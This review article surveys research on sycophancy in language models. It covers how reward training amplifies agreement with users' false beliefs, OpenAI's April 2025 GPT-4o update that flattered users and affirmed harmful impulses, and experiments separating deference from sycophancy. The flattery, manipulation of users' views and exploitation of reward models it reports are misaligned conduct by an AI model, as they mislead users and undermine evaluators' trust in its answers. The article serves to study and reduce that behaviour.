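Suppose every agreeing reply scores 0.5 and every correction scores 0, with *β* = 1. Then *m*₁ is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and *m*₀ is 1. For a model that agrees half the time, *Z* is about 1.32 and the change is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.65 / 1.32, or about 0.12, so agreement rises from 50% to 62%. For a model that agrees 2% of the time, *Z* is about 1.01 and the change is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.65 / 1.01, or about 0.013, so agreement rises only to 3.3%. The table repeats the calculation for larger differences in reward.

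| Agreement before training | Agreement scores 0.5 higher | 2 higher | 4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 13% | 53% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% | 99.8% |

The product *p*₁*p*₀ is largest when the model is evenly split between agreeing with the user and correcting them, so a small reward gap moves that model most and hardly affects one that nearly always corrects the user. This protection weakens as the gap grows. A gap of 2 multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4 whatever the starting point, and the model that moves furthest goes from agreeing 27% of the time to 73%. Doubling *β* has the same effect as doubling the gap. Only a model that never agrees is completely safe, because reweighting cannot create replies that the base model never produces.

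Knowing the fact is not enough to make *p*₁ small. The model also needs a habit of correcting people who have just said something false. Wei and colleagues asked instruction-trained PaLM models whether many false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, were correct. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When the question came from someone who claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too, so *p*₁ was high even though they could tell that the sums were wrong.

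Under the formula, more optimisation can also reverse a trend. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 5. Agreement scores lower on average, and weak optimisation (*β* = 0.1) reduces it slightly, from 50% to 49%. At *β* = 1, the persuasive replies have so much weight that agreement rises to 85%. The sycophantic replies that Sharma and colleagues selected from 4,096 attempts were also high-scoring, so they are a fair guide to what strong optimisation might produce, but not to typical agreeing replies.

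### From ratings to rewards

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an evaluator prefers one reply to another is σ of the difference between their scores. Under this formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means that evaluators choose the agreeing reply over the correction about 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 means they choose it about 88% of the time.

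A weak preference can therefore have a large effect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded in Anthropic's data. If evaluators favoured agreement with false beliefs at that rate, the gap would be about 0.35. A model that initially agreed half the time would then agree 59% of the time at *β* = 1 and 85% at *β* = 5. These figures only illustrate the scale of the effect, since agreement was warranted in many of those comparisons.

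Agreeing replies can also win most comparisons yet earn a lower average reward than corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability that an agreeing reply beats a correction. If four-fifths of agreeing replies are polite and win 70% of the time, while the rest are crude flattery and win 1% of the time, agreement wins 56% of comparisons. But the flattery loses so heavily that the average gap is −0.24, and weak optimisation would make this model agree less.

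Evaluators might prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's false belief. The paper conjectures that shared false beliefs have a stronger effect when people rate answers to their own prompts.

The theorems assume that the reward model has unlimited comparisons and can assign any score to any reply, and that reinforcement learning reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data and make mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. The step from ratings to rewards also requires the evaluators' choices to fit the Bradley–Terry formula, at least approximately. The average gap determines the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. The analysis also treats the user's belief as known to be false, so it does not address whether an unsure model should count the user's claim as evidence.

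### Measuring the tilt

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies from a model told to support the user's view and 64 from the same model told to correct it. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer.

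The team next tested whether these scores predicted behaviour. They sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then applied best-of-*N* sampling to a different model. This method makes a reply *N* × *U*^(*N*−1) times as likely, where *U* is the share of the model's replies that score no higher. With *N* = 16, a reply that beats 90% of the others becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and an average one almost never appears. As *N* grew, the model agreed more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on the rest.

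This helps explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results. The same reward model can reward agreement on one prompt and correction on another, so the total effect depends on the mixture of prompts and on which replies the language model tends to give. The best-of-*N* test is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the replies. The test mainly confirms that the reward model's scores carry over from one model's replies to another's. The researchers also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, but a single comparison cannot show that a reward gap caused the increase.

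The 30–40% figure has problems too. Replies written under an instruction to support the user may be warmer or more assertive than those written under an instruction to check facts, and the reward models may have been scoring that style. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia acknowledge this possibility but did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which a user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests that the answer is blue.

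### Penalising agreement

The paper proposes subtracting a penalty *λ* from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is:

*λ* = (1/*β*) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀

In the simple example where agreement scores 0.5 higher, *λ* is 0.5 and exactly cancels the advantage. The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there, so a model that agreed half the time before training will still agree half the time afterwards. Other preferences learned from the ratings still affect which of the possible agreeing replies, or which of the possible correcting ones, the model gives.

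Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. The single penalty keeps average agreement at its old level, though agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. The paper does not test either version. It cites Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reported that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* sampling.

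The penalty requires a program that can detect agreement. People often imply a view through the way they ask a question, and a reply can support that view without saying so by leaving out the main objection. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) discusses a related approach, in which the reward combines scores on a written list of criteria and the developer can require the weight on sycophancy to be negative. The paper notes that even a large penalty can favour the more sycophantic of two replies if the grader gave it the lower sycophancy score.

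The program must also identify which beliefs are false. Suppose a developer penalises all agreement by 2 points at *β* = 1, and the reward otherwise scores agreement and disagreement equally. A model that used to agree with correct users 90% of the time would then do so only 55% of the time. Fein and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to remove the preference for agreement from their reward models by subtracting a pattern of internal activity associated with siding with the user. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or accepting other drawbacks. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests one way this problem could arise. It describes a model that represents human preferences on a single scale, with honesty at one end and agreement at the other, and so cannot represent an evaluator who values both.

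A developer who can identify false beliefs could reward correct answers directly, without a separate penalty for agreement. If the evaluator responsible for identifying them shares the user's misconception, the penalty will not apply.

The remedy Wei and colleagues tried also depends on known answers. They trained models on claims with known labels, adding a user's opinion that was as likely to be wrong as right, so the opinion gave no help. They first had to remove claims the model could not judge, since on those it could learn only to agree or disagree at random. With this filter, the larger models went back to rejecting false sums almost every time, whatever the user thought. The smallest model, which had probably been guessing at many of the claims, ended up agreeing with every false sum.

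Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also see their results as support for replacing some human ratings with written rules or supervision by other models. But written rules can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

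The researchers used 20 sets of instructions like this to train copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a language model as the judge. They trained other copies on instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was about 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and the first group had the higher rate for all 20 values. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how common the problem is, but the steady growth fits the theory's prediction that training will amplify a preference for agreement, even when no person supplied the ratings.

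## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and training on users' own ratings

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Part of the new training had rewarded replies that users liked. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. The company published a short account that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

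According to OpenAI, the model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger.

### What changed in training

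During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for GPT-4o, which measure whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. The weight on each signal helps determine how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

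A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing reply, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the agreeing reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the correction leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the agreeing reply leads by 0.2 points. By the amplification formula, training would then increase agreement instead of reducing it, even with both signals unchanged.

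### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, as did those of the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on such a test whether it has become more useful or only more flattering.

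Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. Their concern was mostly about tone and style, and they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had researchers working on related issues, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to good test results than to a few testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

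OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI said it would now let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might catch flattery that users grow tired of, but not a false belief that they never realise is false.

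### Do people reward agreement more when the prompt is their own?

A ChatGPT user who clicks a thumbs-up is rating a reply to their own message. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia call this author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people do. Their argument relies on self-agreement, the tendency to prefer a reply that matches one's belief. Someone who states a misconception in a prompt usually holds it, so they are more likely than an independent rater to prefer a reply that agrees with it.

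Suppose each rater picks the reply that matches their own belief 70% of the time. If users with a misconception rate replies to their own prompts, the reply that agrees with them wins 70% of comparisons. If independent people rate the same replies and only 20% of them share the misconception, it wins 38% (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3). The table shows what the amplification formula predicts from these win rates for a model that starts by agreeing half the time, where *β* is the strength of optimisation.

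| Who rates the replies | Agreeing reply wins | Agreement after training, *β* = 1 | Agreement after training, *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the prompts | 70% | 70% | 93% |
| Independent raters, 20% share the misconception | 38% | 38% | 19% |
| Independent raters, 50% share it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Independent raters, 80% share it | 62% | 62% | 81% |

Under these assumptions, independent raters solve the problem for rare misconceptions but do little about common ones. Independent raters also have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

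The April update fits the conjecture, since the model became more sycophantic after OpenAI added ratings from the users who wrote the prompts. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report how independent people would have rated the same replies, so the update does not test the conjecture.

The preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded offer a less direct comparison. Anthropic's crowdworkers and the voters on Chatbot Arena both judged replies to messages they had typed themselves, but the crowdworkers were paid to act as users, while the voters were real users of an open website. Among the voters, the margin in favour of agreement was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 for high-stakes claims. Among the crowdworkers, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. If writing the prompt were all that mattered, the two groups should have behaved more alike. Perhaps a personal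 interest in the answer matters more, though the groups also differed in other ways.

Independent raters can also favour gentle replies. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), participants rated replies to other people's dilemmas and preferred versions rewritten to be more receptive to the asker. This preference was not limited to participants who sympathised with the asker. A receptive reply can still express disagreement, so the result doesn't show that independent raters reward agreement. But it does suggest that replacing users' ratings with independent ones would leave a preference for kindness, which a reward model might confuse with agreement.

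No direct test of the conjecture has been found. Such a test would first record what each author and independent rater believed about the claim, then ask them all to compare the same pairs of replies. Researchers could then train one reward model on each set of ratings and see which model favoured agreement more. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used part of this design. Workers rated conversations they had taken part in, and three outsiders then rated the same conversations, but the study was about similarity of style.

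### Advice without an answer key

OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Sycophancy is harder to identify in such advice than in answers to factual questions, because nobody can look up whether, for example, a person was right to leave a sibling off a party list. The model has also heard only the user's side of the story.

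Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared models' replies with other people's judgements. They tested 11 models on three kinds of material and, among replies that took a clear position, measured the share that affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. Their main result was that models did so 49% more often than humans, though the figures behind it are differences in percentage points rather than relative increases.

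| Material | Humans affirmed | Models affirmed, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 48 points |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% | 51 points |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | no human figure | 47% | – |

The 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 rather than a relative increase. On requests for advice, the only material where the human rate was not fixed, models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. A 49% relative increase over the human rate would have put the models at only about 58%.

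The comparison has weaknesses. The community had blamed the poster in every Reddit post used, so a model choosing its verdicts at random would also have sided with about half of the posters. Most replies to the requests for advice took no clear position, and the main figures exclude them. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, lists the counts (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Across all replies, the models explicitly affirmed the user about 25% of the time and humans 12%, which is still double but a gap of only 13 points. The version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024 and affirmed users in 91% of the replies where it took a clear position, so this tendency predated the April update.

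### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had blamed the poster. In one dilemma, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to either approve or disapprove of the participant's actions.

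| Effect of the approving reply, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined dilemma, first study | Imagined dilemma, second study | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends (7-point scale) | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the adviser but did not make the reply less influential.

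People rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer training on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. The quality advantage was no larger when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's, which gives the author-coupling conjecture no support. But the participants who read about a dilemma were asked to put themselves in the poster's place, so they were not really independent raters.

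Cheng and colleagues compared a model that always approved with one that always disapproved. They included no neutral condition because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings therefore show that people prefer approval to criticism, but not whether they prefer it to balanced advice. Nobody had established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, so some of the approval may have been deserved.

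*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that did include a neutral option. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% of 500 participants chose to continue with the sycophantic one (an even split would have been 33%). Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Yet *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people who were asked what they expect of AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

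Evaluators can check some things without an answer key. In the conversations about real conflicts, fewer than 10% of the approving model's replies mentioned how the other person might have seen the situation, while the disapproving model's replies did so much more often. An evaluator can notice when a reply leaves this out without deciding who was right.

### Models that know who is asking

OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this more systematically by giving their 14 models the same messages with and without a paragraph describing the invented user who sent them. The models included GPT-4o and some from early 2026, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

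Putting the description directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase. When a long technical conversation separated the description from the message, agreement was only 2.4 points above its original level.

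The models also responded to signs of how the user would take disagreement. Without any description, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. This shows that a model can become more agreeable during a conversation without further training on the user's ratings. The users and their messages were synthetic, so the rates do not measure how often real users get undeserved agreement.

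## Telling warranted deference from sycophancy

When a model changes its answer because a user disagrees, it may be trying to please the user or treating the user's opinion as information about the answer. The reply can look the same either way. In October 2026 Shapira and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying who made the same false claim.

### The same claim from different sources

They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic test. They kept the questions each model answered correctly on its own and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. In one version, the user said they believed this option was the answer. In others, the claim came from a friend, a professor of the subject, a standard textbook, several independent sources,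 or a lookup tool the model had called.

Every kind of source changed some answers. The user's opinion influenced models more than a friend's did, but far less than an apparently credible source. Most models shifted their answers nearly as much when the user reported a tool's result as when the tool returned it directly, so a user can give a claim a source's authority just by naming the source. In earlier models, objections backed by citations caused the highest rate of changes from right answers to wrong ones, according to United Nations University's *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, a summary of a Stanford study.

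The researchers also described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose, as a careful reasoner would. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a 90% chance of being right and the source's answer 5%. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the source's answer is right to about 11% for the 20% source, 32% for the 50% source and 81% for the 90% source. The model should therefore switch only for the 90% source. All the source's claims in this experiment were false, so any switch would have been a mistake, but the model could not have known that.

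In another test, the user and an outside source each backed a different wrong option. When the models changed their answers, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin.

The last of these experiments varied who would see the answer. In some prompts, the researchers told the models that the user would see it and might respond, and in others that only a private grader would. In both, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would receive the reply and could use that fact in a separate task where it affected how many points they earned.

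### Resisting users and ignoring corrections

A model can score well on a sycophancy test because it rarely changes its answers. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions the models had initially got wrong and had the user or a credible source suggest the correct answer. These questions made up half of the new test. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

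Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored nearly three-quarters of the suggestions from credible sources. Sonnet 5 accepted almost all of those and most of the unsupported ones. Opus 5 may have resisted more because it was more confident in its original answers, which could justify some of its resistance.

Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested each model with and without an instruction to be less sycophantic. One version told the model to "consider whether it is actually correct before agreeing" with a user's claim. The instructions mentioned only users, but the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources. The reductions in deference to users and to sources were correlated, at 0.87 for the four large models and 0.90 for two small open ones. For one of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B, the same instruction cut accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge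 test, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

### Removing a thousand weights

The two behaviours might change together because they use some of the same parts of the model. To test this, the researchers looked for weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that supported sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had given in to a user, and scored each weight *w* by the estimated effect of setting it to zero:

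score = −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*, averaged over the examples

Here *ℓ* is the model's loss on the sycophantic reply. The loss rises as that reply becomes less likely, so removing a weight with a high score should make the model give in less. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

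| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user's suggestion or doubt | 57.4% | 37.5% |
| Gives in when the user challenges its answer | 84.7% | 48.6% |
| Gives in when the user offers a reason | 89.7% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| Shift towards a correct answer from a reliable source (log-odds) | 6.14 | 2.86 |

A reliable correction originally multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460, but only by about 17 after pruning. None of the examples used to choose which weights to prune involved an outside source. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size left the 57.4% figure unchanged, so the effect depended on which weights the researchers removed.

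They then selected weights again, using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About 39% of these weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the ones selected for sycophancy. Weights selected for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy set by 1% or less. Sycophancy and following a reliable source therefore share part of their mechanism, but most of the selected weights differed, so it may be possible to reduce one behaviour without the other.

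Pruning did not consistently reduce flattery or emotional validation. Llama's comments on users' mathematical solutions became more positive, and a combined measure of social validation fell only from 93.7% to 92.7%. Giving too much weight to evidence may explain why a model accepts a false date, but not why it praises a bad poem. In the experiments with large models, the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not express doubt or explain a disagreement. The pruning results come only from two small open models, and larger ones may work differently.

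### Approval-seeking or over-weighted evidence?

One explanation for sycophancy is that models learn to seek approval because their training rewards agreement. Shapira and colleagues propose instead that models treat claims in the prompt as evidence and give bare assertions too much weight. The first explanation suggests that developers should stop rewarding agreement, while the second suggests teaching models to judge how much support a claim has.

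The source experiments favour the evidence explanation, since a model that deferred only to please the user should not agree with a textbook that contradicts them. The private-grader result also supports it, but less strongly than it first appears. Both versions of the prompt said that only correctness counted, which may have reduced sycophancy in both. A model that learned from human ratings to agree with users may also keep doing so when no user will see its answer.

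Other results suggest that approval plays a part. Opinions given without evidence had more influence when they came from the user than when they came from a friend. The small models also changed their answers when users expressed a wish, as in "I'd be pleased if you said" a particular option. A wish is not evidence that an option is correct, but Llama switched to the user's preferred option on 58% of questions and Qwen on 74%. The instruction to consider a claim before agreeing reduced Llama's rate to 4%, but when users gave a reason for their answer, the same instruction reduced it only from 90% to 79%. Social pressure and apparent evidence therefore seem to affect Llama in at least partly different ways. The result is not conclusive, because a model might interpret a wish as an instruction.

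Both explanations could be right. Training that rewards agreement could teach a model to give too much weight to any claim in its prompt, including claims from textbooks and tools. But ratings can't be the only cause, since Wei and colleagues found that agreement also rose after training on example answers alone.

### Measuring the extra weight given to users

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured how much more a model moves for a user than for someone else. They asked models to estimate probabilities in uncertain cases, such as how an unfinished conversation would end or whether an action was moral. The model gave one estimate with no opinion in the prompt, one after a named third person had predicted the outcome, and one after the user had made the same prediction. The measure is:

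user effect = log-odds(estimate after the user's opinion) − log-odds(estimate after the third person's)

All six models in the main comparison moved further for the user than for the third person. The extra shift in log-odds was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.07, and 1.16 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B, which multiplies them by 3.2. GPT-4o mini moved 0.32 for the third person and only 0.08 more for the user, so most of its shift did not depend on who was asking.

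BASIL also tests whether a model's estimates are consistent with one another. The model estimates the probability of an outcome *X*, and how likely a piece of evidence *E* would be if *X* were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate it should reach after seeing the evidence:

P\*(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) + P(*E* | ¬*X*)(1 − P(*X*))]

The model's Bayesian error is the distance between this figure and its stated estimate. The test needs no answer key, so it can apply to moral questions. But *E* does not include the user's opinion, so the formula gives that opinion no weight. If the model's estimate already matched the formula, any movement towards the user's opinion would count as an error, even if the user were a leading expert.

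Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy had a mixed effect on error overall. It raised the error when a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, and usually lowered it when the model had reacted too weakly. They describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason. The first result is partly arithmetic, because an estimate that is already too high gets worse if it rises further.

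They also trained Llama 3.2 1B to give estimates that followed Bayes' rule more closely. One method reduced the user effect from 1.16 to 0.12 but increased the shift towards a third person from about zero to 0.66. The model became more even-handed largely by shifting more towards other people's opinions.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured the support that models express in ordinary sentences. They wrote 349 claims and had language models turn each into 32 prompts, from users who ranged from sceptical to convinced. Other models estimated how strongly each prompt and reply supported the claim. For every claim, the researchers then fitted a line:

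log-odds(model's expressed belief) = *α* + *β* × log-odds(user's expressed belief)

The score is the average *β* multiplied by 100. A score of zero means the model's answers do not follow the user's opinion. At a score of 20, a user who went from undecided to 90% sure would move a model from 50% to about 61%. The researchers removed prompts that contained new evidence, so that the model would have little justification for any remaining shift toward the user's opinion.

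Among leading models in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. When users assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, those scores rose to 19 and 70, and all 18 models scored higher. For example, a doctor might write that "the patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk" and ask for a report recommending discharge. The model should question that assumption if its own information suggests otherwise. A model that answers truthfully in conversation may still put the user's mistakes into the documents it writes.

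Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could also score near zero. The score therefore needs a companion test of whether the model changes its answer when given good evidence, since Shapira and colleagues found that the two tendencies often go together.

### Training a model to resist and to accept

The trade-off may be avoidable. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to keep correct answers under pressure and to accept corrections when they were wrong. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for each correct answer in the turns that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples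 of resisting and accepting persuasion.

They compared this with training on only one kind of example. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, which newer systems surpassed long ago.

| Training | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

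Training only on resistance nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections, and in some runs it stopped answering questions altogether. Training on both resistance and acceptance improved both abilities. In a separate test, without either kind of training, the model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after a user asked whether it was sure. With training on both, it stayed at about 73%.

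Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined how a smaller model trained this way decided when to switch to another speaker's answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted about 96% of its decisions. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. The model seems to have learned to choose whichever answer it found more plausible after seeing both.

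This training works when a model can recognise a correct answer that it failed to recall. It works less well when only the other person has the relevant information, as when a patient says which pills she took this morning. It also needs questions with known answers. It scores a change of answer by whether the new answer is correct, while Shapira and colleagues would judge the change by the support available beforehand.

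### One disagreement under different tests

In the election example, suppose the model gives 270 votes an 80% chance of being correct and 250 a 20% chance. A user says she teaches American government and that the answer is 250. The model now gives each number a 50% chance.

If people who make that claim are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent of the model's, the model should give 250 a probability of about 69%. But perhaps only half of them really teach the subject and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 60% of the time. Their average reliability is then 75%, and the model should give 250 about 43%. By giving it 50%, the model defers too little under the first assumption and slightly too much under the second.

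*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for human annotators in such cases. A reply is sycophantic if the user gave a cue, the reply moved towards it, and the move made the reply less sound, for example by weakening its factual grounding or independence. A user's claim to be an expert counts as a cue. The table applies this rule and the other tests to the model's move to 50%.

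| Test | What it compares | Result for the move to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim from different sources | The user's claim with an outside teacher's | Similar shifts would suggest general updating, though the weight could still be too great |
| BASIL's user effect | The user's claim with a named third person's | No user effect if a third person who also teaches moves the model as far |
| BASIL's Bayesian error | The reply with an estimate that ignores her opinion | An error if 80% for 270 was consistent with the model's other estimates |
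| Pander Score | Replies to users with different beliefs | Pandering, unless the judges treat her job as new evidence and remove the prompt |
| Balanced training | The reply with the known answer | A move in the wrong direction, because the answer is 270 |
| Three-condition rule | The reply with standards of sound reasoning | Sycophantic only if annotators decide that the reply became less sound |

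Much of the disagreement concerns her claim to teach the subject. BASIL's user effect would measure the wrong thing if the third person were named but had no stated job, because any extra movement might reflect her expertise. The Pander Score avoids this problem by trying to exclude such cases, so it offers little guidance on how a model should treat experts. Under balanced training, the verdict would be the opposite if the correct answer were 250, even though the model had the same information.

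### Why an echo is no second opinion

An evaluator often asks a model for its view to check her own. If the model always repeats her answer, she learns nothing from its agreement, because it would have agreed whether she was right or wrong.

Partial echoing also reduces the value of agreement. Suppose there are two possible answers, the evaluator is right 70% of the time and the model 95%, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens if the model switches to her answer in some of their disagreements, regardless of who is right.

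| Share of disagreements in which the model gives in | Evaluator right when the model agrees | Disagreements she sees per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 32 |
| 20% | 90% | 26 |
| 50% | 81% | 16 |
| 100% | 70% | 0 |

If an evaluator doesn't know that the model gives in, she may treat every agreement as 98% reliable. If the model always echoes her, she would be wrong in 30 of 100 cases while expecting to be wrong in about 2.

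Even warranted deference can cause this problem. In the earlier case, where the model is right 60% of the time and the evaluator 90%, the model's most accurate reply is usually to repeat her answer. But its independent answer would still help her, because she is right 93% of the time when they agree and 86% when they disagree.

Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that she is right. The model disagrees, but after taking her reliability into account, it reports an 86% chance that she is right. If she mistakes this for an independent opinion and combines it with her own 90%, she will conclude that she is right with 98% probability. The model's disagreement has made her more confident because she has counted her own opinion twice.

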